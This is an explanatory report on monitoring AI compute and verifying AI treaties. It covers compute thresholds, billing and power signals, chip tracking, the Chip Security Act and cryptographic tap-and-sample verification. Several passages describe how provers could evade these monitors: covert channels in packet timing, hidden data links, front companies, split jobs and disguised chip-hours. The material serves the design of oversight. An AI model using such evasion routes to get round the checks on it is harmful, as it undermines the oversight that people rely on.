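# Real-time monitoring of AI compute and deployments in democratic and authoritarian states

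## What would it mean to monitor AI in real time?

Real-time monitoring of AI means watching the computers companies use to build and run AI systems closely enough to stop a breach of the rules before it is complete. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, but governments have so far relied on a slower method, in which companies report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking those figures.

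An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through a training run, an enormous computation over text, images and other data. Anyone who has the file can then run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. Deployment is a broader term for putting a model to use, whether for the public or only inside the company that made it.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that carry out many simple arithmetic operations at once. Analysts use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit of measure and convert other chips into "H100 equivalents". Large jobs need thousands of chips working together, so the chips are kept in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Many developers rent this computing power, or compute, from compute providers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the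 industry, lists Amazon as the owner of a giant site at New Carlisle, Indiana, and the AI developer Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Training a leading model takes many more chips at once than running a single copy of it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. Serving millions of users takes far more than a few chips, and most AI compute overall goes to inference. But because a single copy needs so little hardware, many proposals focus monitoring on training.

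### Why compute is the usual thing to watch

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and the finished model are all information, which is easy to copy and move. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Compute, however, depends on physical hardware in data centers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes compute unusually easy to detect, withhold and count.

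Large data centers are the easiest to detect. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch finds such sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often infers their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. By September 2026, its public tracker covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and their combined compute is substantial.

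Compute is simple to withhold in principle, because whoever holds the chips can refuse a customer's job or cut the power, whereas nobody can take back a file that others have copied. Anyone with access to a site can also easily calculate the most computation it can have done by multiplying the number of chips by their known speed and the time elapsed. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so new chips start out with very few companies.

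Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are being used for. Most data centres also host work unrelated to AI, and Sastry and colleagues concede that telling the two apart would require owners to monitor and report how customers use their machines. That monitoring would create privacy problems.

### Compute thresholds and what they miss

Because compute can be counted, lawmakers have used it to decide which models deserve attention. A compute threshold is a quantity above which extra duties apply or a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes two kinds, one based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that make up a training run, and the other on the speed of a cluster in FLOP per second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP,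 and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Such lines are drawn because more compute has reliably produced more capable models. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute behind notable training runs had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, and companies would hardly have paid for that without results. But the paper calls training compute only a high-level proxy for capability, and the proxy has been getting less reliable.

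One cause is better methods. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require 10^25 in a little over two years at the low estimate, or in about seven months at the high one. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how long a fixed threshold stays useful.

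Distillation is another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), a distilled model with 8 billion weights scored 86 per cent on a competition mathematics test, level with a model of 235 billion weights whose training took nearly 60,000 times more compute. A ratio that large makes sense only if it counts the distillation step alone and excludes the earlier training of both teacher and student. Someone still had to do a large training run, but it could have been a different developer, even one in another country, and the distillation step can fall far below any compute threshold.

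Newer models often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Training thresholds exclude the computation done at inference. Barnett sees a partial remedy: if dangerous amounts of reasoning need a great deal of compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters that a regulator already monitors.

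Thresholds can also catch too many models. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments were urging the European Commission to update the threshold. Outsiders cannot be sure which models exceed it. Epoch could not rule out another 22, because many developers do not publish their compute and its estimates from test scores are off by an average factor of 2.2.

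Still, a FLOP count is useful for real-time checks because it accumulates during the training run. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until it is at least partly trained. An inspector can use the crude early count to decide where to look, which is roughly the role Ansari leaves for thresholds, as a first screen with other checks behind it.

### How fast a check has to be

Checks differ in how soon they produce a result. Continuous measurement is the fastest. A power meter or network counter in the data centre sends a reading every few seconds or minutes, and software can compare those readings with a rule and raise an alert within hours. Periodic reports are slower, since a company files its total activity each month or quarter. In an audit, inspectors go through the records of work already done. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly distinguish checks on chip activity, which catch prohibited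 work as it runs, from audits of declared training runs, which catch false declarations later.

A short calculation shows what the delay costs. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips and that each does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, about two-fifths of an H100's rated peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they do 4×10^19 FLOP per second. Dividing 10^26 by that gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10^25 takes about 3 days. The same sum for other cluster sizes gives these times:

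| Chips in the run | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4.8 months |
| 760,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 19 days |

The last row matches Meta's Prometheus, the largest site Epoch AI had observed by May 2026, and the last column matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of. The last row is the fastest case but probably an uncommon one, because data centres often split their chips among many jobs.

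Under quarterly reporting, if the 29-day run begins on the first day of the quarter, the regulator learns of it about two months after the model is finished. By then, the company could have put the model to use or copied it elsewhere. Ordering the company to delete it may not help much because, as Barnett points out, nobody may be able to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

A check is real-time if its result arrives early enough to stop the activity it monitors, so the time allowed depends on the activity. The biggest training runs last for months. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. A quarterly report would catch a nine-month run well before it ended, but it would miss a developer with plenty of chips who only wants to pass a threshold quickly.

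Officials also need time to act on what they learn. Ansari's hardware paper describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which compute providers add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data, and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold. A warning at half of 10^26 FLOP would leave about two weeks if the customer were using 100,000 chips, but less than two days with 760,000. The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so a warning rule that works now will give less notice each year unless someone adjusts it.

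### Monitoring, verification and who is checking whom

Monitoring is the collection of data. Verification is harder because it means establishing that a claim about compliance is true without relying on the word of the party that makes it. The distinction comes from arms control. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes satellites, radar and inspectors gathering information, analysts interpreting it, and political leaders then deciding whether it shows a violation. Their decision is nearly always a judgement, because some doubt remains. The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, so how quickly it needed to detect a violation depended on the threat.

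The prover is the party that must show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for the verifier. The verifier must confirm that the prover's declarations about its compute use are accurate, and satisfy itself that there is no undeclared use in known or hidden data centres. A company's quarterly return helps only with the first task, and only if somebody can test it.

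How monitoring works depends heavily on who the prover is. A government overseeing its own companies can make licences conditional, send inspectors, question staff, impose fines and, as a last resort, cut off their electricity. A state checking a rival has none of these powers on the rival's territory. The prover there may be the government itself, which controls the building, guards, employees and electricity records, and has reason to fear that inspectors are also spies. Barnett observes that a government may have tracked every chip in its territory and still be unable to prove it to others, particularly if some are in military sites it will not open. Ansari's study of deployed models rated twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement methods and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself and wants to cheat.

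### Democratic and authoritarian conditions

People often assume that an authoritarian government could do all this more easily. Testing that assumption requires identifying the features of a political system that affect monitoring. Four stand out: independent courts, a free press, competitive elections, and limits, enforceable by citizens and companies, on the state's access to data. A country's conditions range from democratic to authoritarian depending on how fully it has these features. Most countries are a mixture. Singapore has courts that international businesses trust, but the same party has won every general election since 1959. The United States has competitive elections and a free press, but one of its courts hears requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance in secret.

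The common assumption contains two claims. The first is that authoritarian governments can impose monitoring more easily. If a ministry can order every data centre to install a meter, and no court or opposition party can take up the industry's objections, data centres should install the meters sooner. China's state platform for monitoring computing power is the obvious example.

The second claim is that the data such a government collects are less trustworthy. Courts, journalists and protected whistleblowers slow a government down, but they also expose false figures. Without them, local officials and company managers whose careers depend on good numbers have every reason to inflate their figures, and the ministry may be misinformed about its own country. Foreign governments are in an even worse position because they have no independent sources inside the country.

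Both claims could be true, because a state can have the power to demand data and still receive unreliable data. Democracy doesn't guarantee honest figures either, since a company anywhere may profit from under-reporting. Reliability depends a good deal on the kind of data. An official or employee can enter any number on a form, but a power meter's readings are harder to falsify, as long as the people who want a particular reading have no access to the meter.

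## What can a monitor learn without looking inside the computation?

A monitor can learn a good deal about a data centre's work without reading the customers' code or data. Billing, buying electricity and cooling the machines all leave records. Other signals come from outside the data centre, such as satellite images and chip sales records. The table lists the main signals and their approximate delays.

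| Signal | What it shows | How soon it arrives | Who already has it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Chips rented and hours used, by customer | Hours to days | Compute providers | Chips that developers own; jobs split among providers |
| Customer checks | Who is renting, and who controls the renter | Before service starts | Providers, to varying degrees | Front companies; later changes of use |
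| Power readings | How hard a site is working | Seconds to minutes | Operators and electricity companies | The purpose of the work |
| Network traffic | How chips exchange data with each other and with the outside | Seconds to minutes | Operators | Content; jobs that resemble other jobs |
| Satellite and heat images | Where large sites are and whether they are running | Days to months | Governments and imaging companies | Small sites; the work inside |
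| Chip sales records | The first buyer of each chip | Weeks to months | Chip makers, distributors, customs offices | Resale and smuggling |
| Signal-delay checks | The region a chip is in | Seconds, once set up | A few chip makers, for some chips | Chips that are off or offline; who is using them |

### Billing records and chip-hours

Compute providers usually charge for each chip by the hour, so they already record much of what a regulator would want to know. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving providers a role like that of banks, which must keep records, verify identities and act against money laundering. Billing data and basic technical readings would probably show how much compute a job has used and what general type of job it is. Answering more detailed questions, such as what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety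 test, would require access to the customer's code and data.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, the total is about 2×10^25 FLOP. A single training run using all the chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the fifteenth day. But the bill would look the same if the customer had run a thousand small experiments instead.

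In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) point out that a provider can also act on what it sees, whereas a seller loses control of a chip at the first sale.

Billing records have a large gap. Some leading developers own their data centres, so there may be no customer and no bill for those sites. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover a company's internal use. This would formally close the gap, but the developer would be counting its own compute, with no outside provider to check the count.

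The other gap is that a customer can divide its work among providers. If a developer spreads 10^26 FLOP evenly over four providers, each supplies only a quarter of the total and may truthfully report that no customer crossed the threshold. Heim and Egan suggest that providers share the names of customers approaching a threshold. The providers could limit what they learn about each other's business by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. For smaller customers, Heim and Egan propose that the government collect regional totals every six months. That might show a suspicious trend, but it is much too slow to stop a training run.

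### Knowing who the customer is

Matching records across providers works only if they know who their customers are. A know-your-customer rule would make them find out before they supply large amounts of compute. Ansari lists the usual contents of such a check: the customer's identity, the people who ultimately own it, its key staff and its stated purpose. Heim and Egan would apply the rule only above a high threshold, initially 10^26 operations, to spare the great majority of cloud customers. (Whether a government may compel providers to do this, and to report the results, is a legal question that depends on the country.)

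Identity checks happen before a customer can start a job, but they don't show what the customer does afterwards. They also rely on company records, and a front company can have a real address, a real director and a plausible purpose. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, had to map the ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer as part of its work on how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Few providers would investigate a new customer that thoroughly.

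Stricter checks also affect honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, of the server supplier International Computer Concepts, complains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now face a whole new layer of compliance under US rules issued in November 2026. He still supports the additional safeguards and is unsure how much business they will cost.

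### Power, heat and satellite images

Operators already meter electricity at every large site. The readings are fast and hard to dispute, and they give a rough estimate of computation. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site drawing 100 megawatts could be running about 71,000 of them. Together they would do around 2.5×10^24 useful FLOP a day and reach 10^26 in 40 days. Newer chips that do twice as much computation per watt would take 20 days at the same power. The readings are therefore of little use to an inspector who doesn't know what hardware the site has.

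A small training run is not visible in a large site's total power use. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or about one seven-thousandth of what the New Carlisle site can supply to its computers. The largest current runs would be much easier to see.

Even a large, steady load is ambiguous. Training tends to keep power use high for weeks, while a public service's power use rises and falls with its users' daily activity. But climate simulation, molecular modelling and some financial work also run at full capacity for long periods, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would misclassify them as AI training. Until someone measures that, a power reading can justify an inquiry but is a poor basis for a fine.

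Electricity companies keep their own readings, so a regulator that doubts an operator's figures can compare the two. This works less well where a data centre generates some of its power on site.

Satellite images give much earlier notice. A company needs many months to build a large data centre and install its cooling, so a monitor can know about the site before anyone trains a model there. Infrared images help show whether the site is running, since nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. Ansari notes that infrared images can also expose undeclared data centres. A small cluster in a factory with its own furnaces would be harder to find. No image shows which job is running or for whom. Still, a government can take these pictures without the operator's help, which it would need to get billing records or meter readings.

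### Telling training from other work

Workload classification tries to infer the type of job being run, which the power meter does not show. Researchers record the signals from jobs whose type they know, train a statistical model to recognise the patterns, and apply it to jobs whose type they do not know.

Network traffic is one of the more informative signals. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their results, so traffic inside the cluster is heavy and regular, and comparatively little enters or leaves the building. A model that serves the public receives a stream of separate requests from outside. Ansari describes classifiers that combine network and power readings for the whole cluster with readings from each machine, such as how busy its processor cores and memory are. Another clue is the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running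 total, because AI work consists largely of that operation.

Classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud dataset, recordings from a university computing cluster, identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. This is the figure people quote for the technique. It is an encouraging early result, but the cluster's users had no reason to disguise their work, and Ansari reports that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to disguise theirs. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several providers.

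Even if the classifier were 95 per cent accurate in a commercial data centre, most of its alerts would be false if regulated jobs were rare. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs a day, of which 100 are regulated, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both regulated and ordinary jobs. It would flag 95 of the regulated jobs and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so only about one alert in 54 would be correct. If each alert took an hour to check, the provider would need more than 600 people working eight-hour days, and the classifier would still miss five regulated jobs a day.

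The problem is that regulated jobs are rare, so the best remedy is to examine a group in which they are more common. Large training runs use many chips, and billing records show which customers have that many. If the provider runs the same classifier on only its 1,000 biggest jobs, and these include all 100 regulated ones, it gets 95 true alerts and 45 false ones. A team of twenty could check these alerts in a day.

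If the errors were random, testing each job again the next day would cut the 4,995 false alerts to about 250. The reduction would probably be smaller, because a climate simulation that looks like AI training on Monday will look like it on Tuesday too.

### Sales records and missing chips

Everything so far assumes that the monitor knows where the chips are. Sales records are the natural place to start, since so few companies make advanced chips, but chips become harder to track after the first sale. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. It could be diverted at any of these transactions.

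US controls on exports to China show how much the records can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who put the diversion in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", but court cases include only smuggling that was detected. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents in indictments and press investigations alone, and its higher figures are an attempt to allow for smuggling that those sources missed.

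Investigators have several ways to look for missing chips, but most are slow or work only in particular cases. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method works only if they suspect a shipment before it leaves.

Chips can also turn up by accident. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at IP addresses registered in China, through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet. Lava warned that an IP address is weak evidence of location, because an operator can route traffic through one country while the machine is in another.

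Another method uses the finished model's weights to infer which type of chip it was trained on. Before training, software fills the weights with random numbers, dividing the work among the chip's processing units. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 units and its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, which produces different statistical patterns in the weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that a group called UnemploymentLabs found the Blackwell pattern in DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and other Chinese models. The technique needs published weights, so it comes too late to stop a training run. It also cannot show where the chips were, and the developers may have rented them abroad.

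### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

A monitor can check a chip's location by having a server at a known place, called a landmark, send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Timing replies to several landmarks narrows the area further.

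An operator can make a chip look more distant by delaying its reply, but making it look closer is hard because no signal can travel faster than light. A chip licensed for Singapore could answer a landmark there in a millisecond or two. If the chip were in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is still in Singapore. A slow reply might mean that the chip has moved to China, or only that the network is congested.

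*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours this approach over satellite positioning because GPS signals are easier to falsify. However, it is less precise. CSET's figure for the best achievable accuracy is about 20 kilometres according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on reporting by IEEE Spectrum, and 20 miles (32 kilometres) according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either would usually be enough to identify the country, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia. That distinction hardly matters for a rule about China.

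Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared signal timing with physical, video and postal inspections, inventory software, and other forms of geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspection and signal timing met all four conditions. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. Feldgoise still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious readings, which only show them where to start.

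That follow-up could be a lot of work, because a chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet sends no reply, and neither does a smuggled chip whose new owner has cut it off. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 registered chips are silent on a given day for ordinary reasons. Inspectors would have to account for those 1,000 chips as well as any smuggled ones. A regulator can reduce these false alarms by giving silent chips a few weeks to reply before following up, but the delay also gives smugglers more time.

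A reply also has to come from the right chip, so designers give each chip a secret cryptographic key to sign its messages. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key, which would undermine the check. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips. It is too early to know whether this would work across hundreds of thousands of chips that heat up, age and get repaired.

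Finally, a chip's location does not reveal its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might be serving an American firm's customers in the region or might belong to a training cluster run by a middleman with Chinese connections. The location signal would be the same in both cases, so a regulator would need the provider's customer records to tell them apart.

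### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed that bill as of 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

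The Act may require less than its supporters and opponents suggest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several options, including signal timing, periodic on-site audits and, for American companies that keep secure control of their chips, periodic certificates that all of them are accounted for. If the final law leaves the same choice, the Commerce Department could end up with anything from an automatic daily check to a signed certificate. CSET advised accepting any method that meets its four conditions, which at present would allow signal timing and physical inspections.

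*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objections are easy to check against the bill's text. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a company might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Tens of thousands of chips could go missing in that time if smuggling continued at close to the rate Epoch AI estimates.

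Industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review interview, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

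Better evidence comes from what companies already do. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects readings from a customer's chips and can verify their location. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it stressed that installation was optional and that its chips contained no tracking hardware. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date.

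Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips, so the technology works, at least for owners who cooperate. A smuggler would not install it. The requirement would be more useful if Nvidia compared the number of chips reporting from each neocloud with the number it had sold to that neocloud. It could then ask a customer that had bought 10,000 chips but could show only 8,000 to account for the other 2,000.

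Opponents also fear that a tracking mechanism could become a means of control. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, says the bill's text cannot be read to require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. That answers the charge against the bill, but it doesn't assure foreign buyers that the chips have no kill switch.

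China has raised this worry. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied the allegations, as Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* notes. Answering a timed message is technically very different from obeying an order to shut down. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so a customer can read the code that runs on its servers. But the customer cannot read all the software built into the chip, and has to trust Nvidia about what the rest does.

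## Can a computation be checked without exposing its contents?

Outside signals such as power use do not show which model a cluster is training, on what data or for what purpose. An inspector could find out by reading the code and records, but few companies would agree to that, because the same files hold the model's weights, the developer's methods and customers' conversations. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm particular facts about a computation without exposing its contents.

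Many of their proposals use cryptographic commitments. The owner runs a record through a hash function, a calculation that turns a record of any length into a short string of characters, and hands over only the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the record, and changing one letter of the record produces a completely different string. If the owner later has to produce the record, anyone can hash it again and check that the strings match. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing language-model services, describes a version that adds a random number to the record before hashing, so that an outsider can't identify the record by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

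A cryptographic commitment shows that nobody has altered a record since the commitment was made, but the record could have been false from the start. The verifier therefore also needs some control over how the record is made and a way to test whether it is accurate.

### Recording first and judging later

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a design that does both. It is a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours international limits on AI development. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which prover and verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world. The design works like this for a single customer request:

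1. The request enters a group of AI servers through an optical cable. A network tap on the cable copies the traffic and hashes it in small batches. The tap can't tell a chatbot question from a software update, so it hashes everything.
2. The hashes leave on another cable, which a splitter divides so that both sides receive the same stream. The prover has its own copy of the traffic and recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
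3. The prover stores the traffic and keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover feeds the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. These computers confirm that the traffic matches the hashes. They then run the job again, with the model and settings that the prover declared, and compare the result with the recorded one.
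6. If the results agree, software assesses whether the job obeyed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
7. The sealed environment contains at least three separate systems, of which the prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. An answer leaves only if all three agree, and both sides see it. If nothing is wrong, it may be just the list of hashes they checked.

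The arrangement is elaborate so that neither side has to trust a chip the other made. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. Here each side uses its own computer to check the other's. The parts that both sides must inspect are mostly optical. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector with a microscope can see whether anyone has tampered with it.

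Each side's trusted computer can be small and slow because it can pass the heavy calculation to an ordinary AI chip. The trusted computer gives the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't copy that answer and can match it only by doing the calculation.

Network taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, used 60 specialised devices in Frankfurt to capture and time-stamp its trading traffic. An AI treaty would need a stricter version. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) contains a detailed design for one, which has not yet been built. A cheating prover could hide messages in the timing of packets or in spare header fields, so the device would re-time the traffic and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. Cankaya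 and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

It also suits inference better than training, because a few hundred chips can serve a model on their own and little besides text has to cross the boundary. For a large training run, either the boundary must enclose the whole cluster or the taps must handle data from much faster cables.

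### What a random sample can catch, and how soon

Re-running every job would take a second data centre, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the recorded jobs break the rules. A single check then has a 0.999 chance of finding nothing. The chance that 3,000 checks all find nothing is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation.

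The formula does not include the total number of jobs. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, and 3,000 checks work as well there as they would in a data centre a hundredth of the size.

Capture is continuous, but the judgement comes whenever the verifier asks for it. Cankaya sets no deadline and sees an advantage in waiting, because inspectors can go back to old records with better software, and a cheater can't know what that software will look for. A monitor who wants to stop a violation needs an answer sooner. If the sealed environment completes 3,000 checks a day, spread evenly, the time to a 95 per cent chance of detection depends on the size of the violation:

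| Share of recorded work that breaks the rules | Checks needed | Time at 3,000 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 14 minutes |
| 1% | 300 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1 day |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10 days |

These times exclude the wait for each re-run to finish, which may be seconds or minutes for a chatbot request but is longer for training. If one training step occupies 100,000 chips for ten seconds, a sealed environment with 100 similar chips would need almost three hours to repeat it. Checking only a slice of the step would be quicker. Even with such delays, a secret training run that used a tenth of a monitored cluster could be detected within a day, long before a month-long run was complete.

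The shares in the table have to be shares of computation, because if a month-long training run counts as one job among billions of chatbot requests, a random sample of jobs will almost certainly miss it. Cankaya recommends sampling small units, such as a single forward pass (one trip of the data through the model), so that a big run counts as a great many units.

Sampling is also unsuitable for detecting rare but serious events. The fleet handles 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 per cent is 17 million. If one request that day helped somebody build a weapon, 3,000 checks would have about a one in six million chance of finding it, and the user would already have the answer.

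Cankaya argues for sampling on the grounds that it deters cheating. A state that wants to stay in a treaty while breaking it must avoid detection every time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss the state would suffer if caught, exceeds the expected gain. Sampling therefore deters cheating only if that loss is substantial.

### Work that nobody recorded

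The verifier can sample only what the taps have recorded. If the prover runs a job on chips with no tap, more checks will not reveal it. The same is true if the prover moves data in or out by a hidden cable, a radio signal or a disk carried by an employee.

Cankaya's design therefore requires physical security. Guards or cameras must record who enters the data centre and which machines they touch. Sensors must detect suspicious radio and acoustic signals, inspectors must examine randomly chosen splitters and other parts, and the cabling needs continuous attention.

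Cankaya thinks keeping hidden signals below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than blocking them all. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry around twenty words of text a second, enough for a secret model to advise a handful of people. A leak at that rate would matter little under a limit on training but could matter a great deal under a ban on particular uses.

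Another safeguard is to account for all the computing that the site could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre operator showing that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose that 100,000 chips run for 30 days and the verifier can account for 95 per cent of their time. The remaining 3.6 million chip-hours could still supply about 5×10^24 useful FLOP, half the EU's threshold. This is too little for a secret run at the frontier but enough for a smaller one. The accounting is also inexact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and a cheater could pass off other work as this repetition.

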